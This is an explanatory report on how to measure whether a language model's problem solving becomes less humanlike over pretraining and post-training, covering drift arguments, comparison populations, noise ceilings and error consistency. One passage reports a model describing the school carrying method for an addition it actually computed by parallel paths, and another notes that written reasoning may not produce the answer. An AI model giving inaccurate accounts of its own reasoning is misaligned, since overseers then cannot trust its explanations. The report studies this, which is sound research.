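# Measuring how humanlike a model's problem solving is across training

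## Why later training might make a model less humanlike

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people, so what it can do with a problem after this stage comes mainly from human writing. They then train it further to give useful or correct answers, and a growing share of this later training rewards correct answers however the model reached them. The later training may make the model's problem solving less humanlike.

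### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a document, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Some documents contain people's written solutions, so training depends partly on how people solve problems, though steps they do in their heads and never write down have no direct effect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. If the writer forgot to carry a digit, training raises the probability of the resulting wrong digit, just as it would have raised the probability of the correct one.

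A base model has only learned to predict the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of a family of open models. Their base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text and then from 100 billion tokens of selected material, into which the developers deliberately mixed instructions and step-by-step "thinking traces". So a recent base model is already some way from a plain record of human writing.

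Post-training is all training after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Whether it learns to imitate human problem solving depends on who wrote the examples. In Olmo 3, the examples with long reasoning are synthetic, or written by other models, so the model imitates people only indirectly.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, people (or a model of their preferences) rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. The ratings reflect what readers like, which may favour familiar-looking explanations, but they contain little information about the method used to solve the problem. Developers sometimes deliberately keep the reasoning from the raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a helpfulness reward that scored only the final summary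 of each response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. Human judgment can also play only a small part in the ratings. The preferences behind that reward came from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks for correctness, instead of preferences, to decide which answers to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, software tests and proof checkers among the possible checks. DeepSeek-AI's first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a nearly pure example because the developers applied the method directly to a base model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and received rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The training algorithm then scored each answer by subtracting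 the group's mean reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Ignoring the formatting reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, whatever the tokens contain. A pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same score as the step that solved the problem, and the score is not based on how people solve problems.

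A model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to its answer. Researchers first got models to write one by asking for it in the prompt, which improved results in arithmetic and similar tasks. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do this without any examples to copy. During training, its responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

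Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Running the same test on each checkpoint can show when a change begins. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of an older and smaller model, OLMo 2, shows how closely spaced checkpoints can be, with one every 1,000 updates in supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in training on preferences, and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

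### The argument for drift

Drift here means that a model becomes less similar to a stated human group, on a stated measure, over training. One reason to expect it is that a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how humanlike the method is. Two methods that reach the right answer equally often get the same reward on average. If an unfamiliar method reaches it more often than the one a person would have used, the reward favours the unfamiliar method.

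Some developers see moving away from human reasoning as an advantage. DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration, and wrote that replicating human thought prevents the discovery of "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model over 10,400 steps.

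Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned the argument into theorems. They imagine a fixed distribution P of what people would write, chain of thought and answer together, in response to a prompt x. The drift of a model π is then

LD(π) = the average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplies the human probability of each thing people might write by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the model's, then adds up the results. If people write a certain solution half the time, it contributes nothing when the model also writes it half the time, but 0.5 × ln 500, or about 3.1, when the model gives it a probability of 0.001.

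Supervised fine-tuning has a proven limit on how far it can move a model from human language, because the model approaches a fixed set of examples at a fixed distance from that language. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no such limit, because it can make every humanlike chain of thought arbitrarily improbable while the model's chance of a correct answer stays the same or rises.

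This result concerns what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller are clear that permitting a change doesn't cause it. A further theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, sounds stronger but is partly true by definition. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that stops giving them moves away from the human distribution even if its method is ordinary. The paper's reply is that if a model gave humanlike wrong reasoning and then a right answer on a problem most people fail, its words would no longer have their usual meaning. That seems right for hard problems, but it doesn't help with easy ones, where correct human reasoning is common.

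There is some direct evidence as well. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and when DeepSeek-AI added a reward for sticking to one language in the successor model, performance fell slightly. (Bilingual people mix languages too, as Sullivan and Koller point out, so this is weak evidence of anything alien.)

### The argument against it

The opposing view is that post-training mostly selects among habits the model already has. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model itself writes, so a method it never produces can't be rewarded. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out this argument before disputing its conclusion. Experiments give the opposing view some support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when given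 tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered about 90% of one model's gain on competition problems by substituting the trained model's token at roughly 4% of positions.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer the most developed version. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, because predicting text means predicting the people who wrote it and the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, a helpful assistant. They expect training to reuse the model's ability to simulate characters because adapting it is simpler than building a new kind of agent. In a summary of the same work, Anthropic went further and wrote that its developers would not know how to train an assistant that was not humanlike.

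The persona account counts less against drift in problem solving than it first appears to, because it is mainly about character, meaning an assistant's goals, traits and approach to tasks. Marks and colleagues set aside strange mistakes, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, as failures of execution by the underlying model. A model could therefore keep a humanlike persona and still do arithmetic in a way no person does.

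Selection alone can also make a model less humanlike. Suppose one writer in a thousand uses some trick, and training makes the model use it every time. The model now resembles very few people, even though the trick itself is human. Small human steps can also add up to something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning joins simple skills into chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

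Marks and colleagues also expect the case for selection to weaken as developers scale up post-training. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, but they had not found their account less useful that year.

### Where selection might end

A 2026 post on an AI safety forum combines the two arguments using an imagined model that has learned to predict three people, one rude, one careful, and one clever and honest. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model sound more like the last two, and light reinforcement learning may do much the same. The author suspects that under heavy reinforcement learning, the model picks up strategies that none of the three people would use. The open questions are where this shift happens and how to measure it.

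Sullivan and Koller's partial answer is that the amount of training may matter less than whether the base model could already do the task. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. Other models then read the start of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. Qwen could already solve many of the problems (about 61% on a generous count, against 79% after reinforcement learning), and its reasoning was as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% and had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow.

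We would expect this pattern if drift comes with new skills. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and the "already able" group contains only one model, Qwen, which differs from the others in more than its starting score. The readers were also language models, so the test is only indirect evidence of legibility to humans.

### Answer, process and internal activity

"Humanlike" can describe three things about a model, including its answers and its process, meaning the sequence of steps it takes. A model can easily be humanlike in one of these and not in another. For example, the school method for 36 + 59 adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Another method estimates that the sum is somewhere in the nineties, works out separately that it must end in 5, and combines the two. Both methods give the same answer, so comparing only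 answers won't reveal that the processes differ.

A model's internal activity, meaning the numbers inside the network as it computes, is separate from its answers and its explanations of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (the full study is Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One path computed a rough total while a parallel path computed the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Both the answer and the explanation were humanlike, but the explanation did not match the internal computation.

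Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a stranger case in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. It represents each number as positions on a set of circles.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to work out for itself how to add internally. If so, the mismatch between its explanation and its method may date from pretraining. An odd mechanism in a finished model is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning put it there, and detecting drift requires comparison with earlier checkpoints. A chain of thought also may not show how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers does not by itself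 ensure that the written reasoning produces them.

A model can be humanlike without being correct or safe. People make errors and hold biases, and a model that faithfully matched them would do the same. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training lowers the fit to human choices, and they suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite these biases. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, whereas an unfamiliar method such as adding numbers on circles harms nobody.

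### The families of measure

Researchers have tried to measure resemblance to people in several ways:

- Comparisons of errors and difficulty ask whether a model fails the same problems that people fail.
- Comparisons of thinking time ask whether a model writes its longest chains of thought on the problems that take people longest.
- Prediction of choices scores how much probability a model gave to what participants in psychology experiments actually did.
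- Reading-time studies test whether people slow down at the words to which a model gave low probability.
- Brain scores record how well a model's internal activity predicts the brain activity of people who read or hear the same material.
- Strategy analysis sorts solutions by the method behind them and compares how often people and models use each method.
- Ratings of intelligibility ask people how well they can follow a model's reasoning.
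- Move-matching accuracy, in chess and Go, is the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move a human played.

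## Which people the model is compared with, and how well people match each other

All of these measures need data from a particular group of people, and a similarity score means little unless the researcher names that group. Most adults know 8 + 5 by heart, while many six-year-olds count it out on their fingers, so a model that recalls 13 resembles the adults and not the children.

### Whose data stand for people

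Psychologists have mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, a review of how psychology journals describe their participants, cites estimates that such people make up 70% to 90% of samples. The review examined 1,293 samples from British journals published between 2021 and 2023. Participants from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together made up 8.7% of them.

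Many participants are also university students. Recruiting students in more countries only partly helps, because students everywhere are unusual in a similar way. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, reports on a study of 95 countries in which higher education, but not wealth, made people culturally more similar to Western nations.

Models resemble some populations more than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its average answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70 across 49 countries).

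The same researchers also tested thinking style, which is closer to problem solving than opinions on religion or politics are. Test-takers choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Choosing hair and beard groups them by category, while choosing hair and shampoo groups them by use. GPT's average was closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Even the closest human group can differ greatly from the model, though, as GPT was an outlier among all the human groups on two of the main dimensions of the survey data.

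The choice of comparison group matters when measuring drift because post-training could make a model less like one population and more like another. A falling score against American students would not show whether the model was becoming more like Kenyan farmers or less like every group of people.

### Averages and individuals

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare a model with a group's average or with the group's individual members. Suppose ten people each solve 20 subtractions such as 62 − 47. Five always count up from the smaller number (3 to reach 50, then 12 more, making 15), and the other five always use the written method and borrow a ten. Counting up then accounts for 50% of the group's solutions, although each person uses it either always or never.

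A model that picks one of the two methods at random on each problem also counts up about 50% of the time, so it matches the group average. But it uses the same method as any one person on only about 10 of the 20 problems, and nobody in the group switches methods. A second model that always counts up does so 50 percentage points more often than the group average, yet it uses the same method as five of the ten people on every problem.

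We think comparing the model with individual people is closer to what most people mean by "humanlike" than comparing it with an average. Averages are easier to work with because much of the randomness in individual answers cancels out.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently tomorrow, so even a perfect model of people can't score 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score a measure could reach given this variation. For a model's correlation with a group average, researchers often estimate it as follows:

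1. Split the participants at random into two halves and average each half's answers to every item.
2. Correlate the two lists of averages, and repeat with many random splits to get a typical correlation r.
3. Apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r). Each half contains only half the people, so its averages are noisier than the full group's. The correction estimates the reliability of the full group's averages.
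4. Take the square root. This is the ceiling, and the model's correlation divided by it is the normalised score.

The figures in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which compares a model's judgments of how safe places look with people's ratings of images, make a convenient example. Over 2,000 random splits, the two halves of the raters correlated at 0.356 on average. The correction gives 0.712/1.356 = 0.525, and the square root of that is about 0.72. The model's correlation with the human averages was 0.262, so its normalised score is 0.262/0.72, or about 0.36. (The paper prints a ceiling of 0.737, which doesn't quite fit its own reliability figure, but the score rounds to 0.36 either way.)

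The square root is needed because both halves of a group are noisy when they are correlated with each other, while comparing people with a perfect model would involve noise only in the human data. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reviews the literature and finds that most researchers leave out the square root, treating the corrected reliability as the maximum correlation when it is the maximum share of variance a model could explain. In the example, this mistake would raise the model's score from 0.36 to 0.50. When the score is itself a share of explained variance (R²), the square root should be left out.

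For the same reason, a model can match half of a group better than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one model's predictions of ideological differences correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at 0.35 with each other. The model still fell short of a perfect prediction, which could have reached about 0.59, the square root of 0.35.

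Doing as well as a person and doing as well as possible are therefore different standards. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes a ceiling for each. The lower ceiling is the correlation between each rater and the average of the others, which measures how well a typical person predicts the group. The higher ceiling is the score of an ideal model that predicts the true average exactly. The two ceilings can be far apart when single answers are noisy. In the street-safety data, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, so even a perfect model of the average would correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.37. Low similarity to individuals may therefore reflect noise in their ratings more than a poor model.

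Split-half ceilings also count lasting differences between people as noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that the usual estimates are too low when participants differ in this way, which makes models look better than they are. They recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which in our example would be 0.26 to 0.36. They add that the true ceiling is lower if the aim is to capture only what people have in common.

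If the problems and the people stay the same, the human ceiling is the same for every checkpoint, so dividing by it can't turn a fall into a rise. The model's own consistency is a bigger concern when measuring drift. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates the highest observable correlation as the square root of the product of human and model reliability. If human reliability is 0.81 and the model's reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.81, that maximum rises from 0.72 to 0.81. A later checkpoint could therefore look more humanlike only because its answers vary less between runs.

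### Variety within the group

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether groups of people simulated by a model vary as real groups do. They used earlier data in which people had chosen, on two occasions, the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. For each word, they compared the distance between one person's two choices with the average distance between different people's choices. If everyone shared the same loose association, the two distances would be about equal. The diversity score is the gap between these distances divided by √2, averaged over people. For example, distances of 20 within a person and 45 between people give 25/1.41, or about 18.

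Real people scored 15.82 on average, and no model scored close to that. The researchers also compared pairs of small models, one of which had received further training on human or AI preferences. The model with the further training was usually less diverse. Models built on Google's Gemma were an exception when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. In a second task, which involved judging which of two things was more similar to a third, most models again showed less variety than people. People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals, but the models generally didn't reproduce this difference.

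This is decent evidence that preference training narrows a model's range, but it covers only part of post-training. In most pairs, the comparison model had already been instruction-tuned, and the one true base model gave too many invalid answers to be useful. None of the pairs isolates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Asking one model many times doesn't reproduce the variety among people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the highest possible rating on every trial with the word "only", while people's ratings varied. Raising the temperature didn't produce humanlike variety, since it only adds randomness to the model's existing distribution.

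Even a large group of different models gives less varied answers than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a tree. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer received 69% of the models' votes on average, against 36% of people's first answers. Oak received 95% of the models' votes and 31% of people's. Yet 92% of the models' votes went to answers that some person had also given, so nearly every answer was humanlike on its own.

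Losing variety can raise a similarity score. Suppose seven in ten people solve a problem by counting up and the other three use the written method. A model that counts up 70% of the time matches the group's mix and agrees with a randomly chosen person 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always counts up has no variety, but it agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Measures that count agreements would score the second model higher, so we'd want to report a measure of spread alongside them.

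### Telling the model who the person is

One remedy for a model whose answers are too uniform is to describe the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, their large collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. They added a short interview before each transcript that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where these were known. They then checked whether the model predicted that person's choices better with the interview than without it.

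It barely did, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, where d is the difference in prediction scores divided by their standard deviation. This held for both base and instruction-tuned models, and in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

One possible explanation is that each transcript already contains the person's earlier choices in the session, which may be more useful to the model than their age. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also found little benefit from personal data beyond demographic facts. Simulations built from rich personal data predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629.

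Persona descriptions can still help a model match a group. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that persona descriptions brought the spread of a model's answers much closer to the human spread in two of three experiments. This is compatible with the Psych-201 result, because a model can produce the right mix of answers while assigning them to the wrong people. Adding persona descriptions to a test may therefore make a later checkpoint look more humanlike without making it better at predicting a single person.

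### Novices, experts and what counts as drift

The choice of comparison group matters most when a model gets better at a task. If a base model makes beginners' mistakes in chemistry and its post-trained version solves the problems as a chemist would, the model has become less similar to beginners, but it is debatable whether this counts as drift.

One reason to do so is that most people are not experts, and many uses of humanlike models depend on ordinary errors. Binz and colleagues hope for models that simulate learners, which could help teachers design better courses. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, show that a capable model can simulate learners poorly. They took 630 steps from ten students who talked through chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice would. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model responded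 with a tidy multi-step solution. It also predicted an average 69% chance of success per step, while the students succeeded on about 36% of steps. With more context about the problem, its average prediction rose to 83%.

The counterargument is that people change in the same way. A student who becomes a chemist stops making beginners' mistakes, and we don't consider the chemist's thinking less human. GPT-4.1's failure also has a human counterpart, since experts often overlook what beginners don't understand. Borchers and colleagues call this the "expert blind spot" and suggest that the model got it from training text full of polished, expert-like solutions. If so, some of the difference between the model and novices comes from pretraining. They didn't test base models, so their results don't show how much post-training adds.

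We find the second argument persuasive up to a point, but a model can resemble experts too easily if we compare only answers. If an expert and a model each get 95 of 100 problems right, they must be both right or both wrong on at least 90 of them, however different their methods are. A claim that a model has become expert-like therefore needs evidence from its mistakes or its methods.

One model can also be more accurate than another yet resemble people less. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 people with eight models on a test with eight kinds of abstract pattern. Phi-4 got only 32% of the items right, against 83% for people, but it tended to do worse on the same patterns as people did (r = 0.78). Llama-3.3-70B was far more accurate than Phi-4, but its results followed people's less closely (r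 = 0.42). These correlations are rough because each is based on only eight patterns.

A reasonable approach is to compare every checkpoint with both novices and experts, and to measure how similar the two groups are to each other. If the similarity between experts and novices is 0.4, a model whose similarity to novices falls to 0.4 is no less like them than experts are. If the model also becomes more similar to experts, it may be learning what people learn. If it becomes less similar to both groups, growing expertise doesn't explain the change. Chess is unusually well suited to these comparisons because researchers can tune models to imitate players of a given strength. Even in chess, the way people play can change, since strong players now learn from machines.

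## Whether people and models fail on the same problems

Correct answers look the same however a solver reached them, so mistakes are often better evidence of the solver's method. If a model and people succeed and fail on the same problems, the same features may make those problems hard for both.

### Error consistency

The simplest way to compare a person with a model is to give them the same problems and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This observed agreement rises with accuracy, since two solvers who are usually right will agree on most problems for that reason alone.

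To correct for this, suppose the two solvers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated. They are then both right on a share p₁p₂ of the problems and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds this, divided by the amount by which perfect agreement would exceed it:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

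A κ of 1 means the two solvers fail exactly the same problems, 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than expected by chance. Psychologists and medical researchers already used this formula, Cohen's kappa, to compare human raters. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks.

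Suppose a person gets 80% of a set of problems right, a base model gets 70% right, and their observed agreement is 0.74. Expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so κ is 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32. After post-training, the model gets 95% right and observed agreement rises to 0.80. Expected agreement rises to 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77, so κ falls to 0.03/0.23, or about 0.13. By this measure, the model has become much less similar to the person.

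Much of the fall follows from the change in accuracy, however. Two solvers with different accuracies can't agree on everything, and the most they can agree is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. This limits κ as well:

| | Base model | Trained successor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (person: 0.80) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Observed agreement | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| κ | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Highest possible agreement | 0.90 | 0.85 |
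| Highest possible κ | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| κ as a share of the highest possible | 0.43 | 0.38 |

As a share of its possible maximum, κ has only fallen from 0.43 to 0.38.

Suppose there are 200 problems and the person fails 40 of them. The base model fails 60, including 24 that the person also fails (chance would give 12). The successor fails 10, including 5 that the person also fails (chance would give 2). The share of the model's mistakes that the person also makes has therefore risen from 40% to 50%. Depending on the measure, the same data can show a large fall in similarity, a small fall or a rise. We wouldn't treat a lower κ as evidence of drift unless the two checkpoints had similar accuracy, or the result also held after allowing for the maximum κ possible given each checkpoint's accuracy.

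Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that a model can score as less similar to people just because it is more accurate than they are. For example, a model that never makes a mistake has a κ of exactly 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

As a remedy, they suggest using problems that people get right half the time. Expected agreement is then 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and κ is the share of problems on which the model would have to copy the person's success or failure, with unrelated results on the rest, to produce the observed agreement. This doesn't remove the limit, though. A model that gets 95% of such problems right can agree with people on at most 55% of them, so its κ can't exceed 0.10.

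### When few mistakes remain

The successor's score in the example depends on ten mistakes. If each has an even chance of being one the person also makes, another set of ten could easily contain from two to eight shared mistakes. That would put κ between 0 and 0.26, or between 0% and 75% of its maximum. With 200 problems, the difference between 0.43 and 0.38 is too small to distinguish from chance.

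The problem gets worse when both solvers are very accurate, because the denominator of κ, 1 − expected, becomes small. If a model and a human expert each get 95% of 200 problems right, one more shared mistake raises κ by about 0.1.

Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for κ, which a researcher can calculate by bootstrapping. The researcher draws problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values gives the interval. In their simulations, where the true κ was 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 problems. They advise using at least 1,000 problems and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%.

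This advice is hard to follow across a whole training run. If the final model fails a quarter of the problems, the base model may fail almost all of them, and κ is as unstable near zero accuracy as it is near perfect accuracy. Changing the problems between checkpoints would avoid this but make the scores harder to compare.

### The original findings and their limits

Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who had each seen images for a fifth of a second and sorted them into 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen standard networks classified the same images. The largest test used 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a κ of 0.068 with people.

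The networks were much more consistent with one another than with people. CORnet-S, an additional network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

The conclusion seems right to us, but κ adds less support than it appears to. If naming the shape counts as correct, the people's accuracies ranged from 62% to 86%, while ResNet-50's was 18%. By our calculation, accuracies this far apart limit the average κ between people and the network to about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the possible maximum. Pairs of people could reach a much higher κ because their accuracies were closer. The best evidence of a difference in strategy is that people mostly named the shape and the network mostly named the texture, which the accuracies already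 show.

Later work on vision has found somewhat higher figures: *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and newer models. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 networks and confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the networks. But the intervals for similarly ranked networks overlapped, so it was unclear which of them was more humanlike.

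People also differ a good deal from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another vision study, κ between pairs of people in a group of ten averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.2 would be far below that average but still within the range of human pairs.

Even a high κ would not show that two solvers work the same way, because different methods can produce the same answers, as with the two ways of adding 36 and 59. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

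We'd also qualify the claim that solvers who use the same method must fail on the same problems. Two people who subtract by the same written method and make only occasional careless slips would slip on different problems, giving a κ near 0. A low κ is therefore informative only if each solver tends to fail the same problems again on a second attempt.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people's errors in everyday reasoning were broadly consistent when questions were repeated, and that inattention and guessing could not fully explain them. The study also compared people's answers with those of language models. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, matched individual participants as closely as participants matched one another in 15 of 22 combinations of question type and prompt format. This is a much closer match to people than the early vision studies found, though the language models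 also closely resembled each other.

### Whether they give the same wrong answer

Error consistency uses only whether each answer is right. Suppose a child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column of 62 − 47 and gets 25, while a model answers 16. Both are wrong, so the pair counts as agreement in κ, although nothing suggests that the child and the model share a misunderstanding.

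A finer test is to take only the problems that both solvers fail and measure how often they give the same wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question with k options, two solvers who each pick a wrong option at random will agree with probability 1/(k − 1), or one time in three if there are four options.

Language models agree with one another far more often than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

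Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. This may mean that models converge as they improve, but it doesn't show whether they are becoming more like people. Models could agree on a wrong option because it would fool most students too, or because of a quirk that only language models have. Telling the two apart requires data on which wrong options people choose.

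Random guessing is also too low a baseline. If two models both tend to pick option C when unsure, their wrong answers will often match without any shared misunderstanding. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which keeps its preferences for certain options but breaks the link to particular questions. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with each of three Claude models more often than in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which failed only 12 of the questions that GPT-4.1 failed.

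The same study lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for these shared mistakes, so some of them may not be mistakes at all. Such flaws matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions, a model that solves all of those questions will still be marked wrong on them. They would make up about 7% of the recorded mistakes for a model that scores 70%, but 40% for one that scores 95%. A late checkpoint fails few questions, so checking the key for those by hand would take little work, and we think it is essential.

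*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the mistakes that people and GPT-4o made on the same test. Both were shown photographs of the eye region of a face and chose which of four words described what the person was thinking or feeling. The researchers counted how often people and the model chose each wrong word for each expression, then correlated the two sets of counts.

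GPT-4o's pattern of mistakes was fairly similar to people's when faces were upright, but not when they were upside down. People who misjudged a "threatening" face tended to call it "angry" in either orientation. GPT-4o did the same with upright faces but switched to "scared" when they were upside down, which was the mistake people were least likely to make. Its accuracy on upside-down faces also fell below chance, but accuracy alone would not have shown that it was making different kinds of mistakes.

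GPT-4o's wrong answers were also more concentrated on a single option than people's. This can inflate a model's score, as it can on other measures that count agreements.

Same-wrong-answer agreement depends less directly on accuracy than κ does, which makes it attractive for measuring drift. But as a model improves, there are fewer questions that both it and the person fail, and those that remain are probably the hardest or the most flawed. A fairer comparison of two checkpoints would use only questions that the person and both checkpoints fail, if there are enough.

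### How hard each problem is

Comparing single answers wastes information when many people have attempted each problem. One person's failure may be a slip, but if 90% of people fail, the problem is hard for people. Item difficulty is the share of a given group that fails a problem. To compare item difficulty between people and a model, researchers sample the model's answer to each problem several times, calculate its success rate, and correlate those rates with people's success rates. They often use Spearman's correlation (ρ), which compares only the order of the problems from easiest to hardest.

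This is closely related to error consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that when the comparison is with a group, κ can be rewritten as

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected),

where m is 1 if the model gets a problem right and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the share of people who get it right. The covariance, Cov(m, p), is positive when the model tends to succeed on problems that most people solve. So κ against a group is already a measure of shared difficulty, on a scale that depends on accuracy.

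The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is useful for this comparison because many people have attempted it. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave each person a handful of tasks from a set of 800, with up to three attempts per task. On the 400 easier "training" tasks (so called because they were intended for developing AI systems), people succeeded 59.9% of the time on the first attempt and 76.2% of the time within three attempts.

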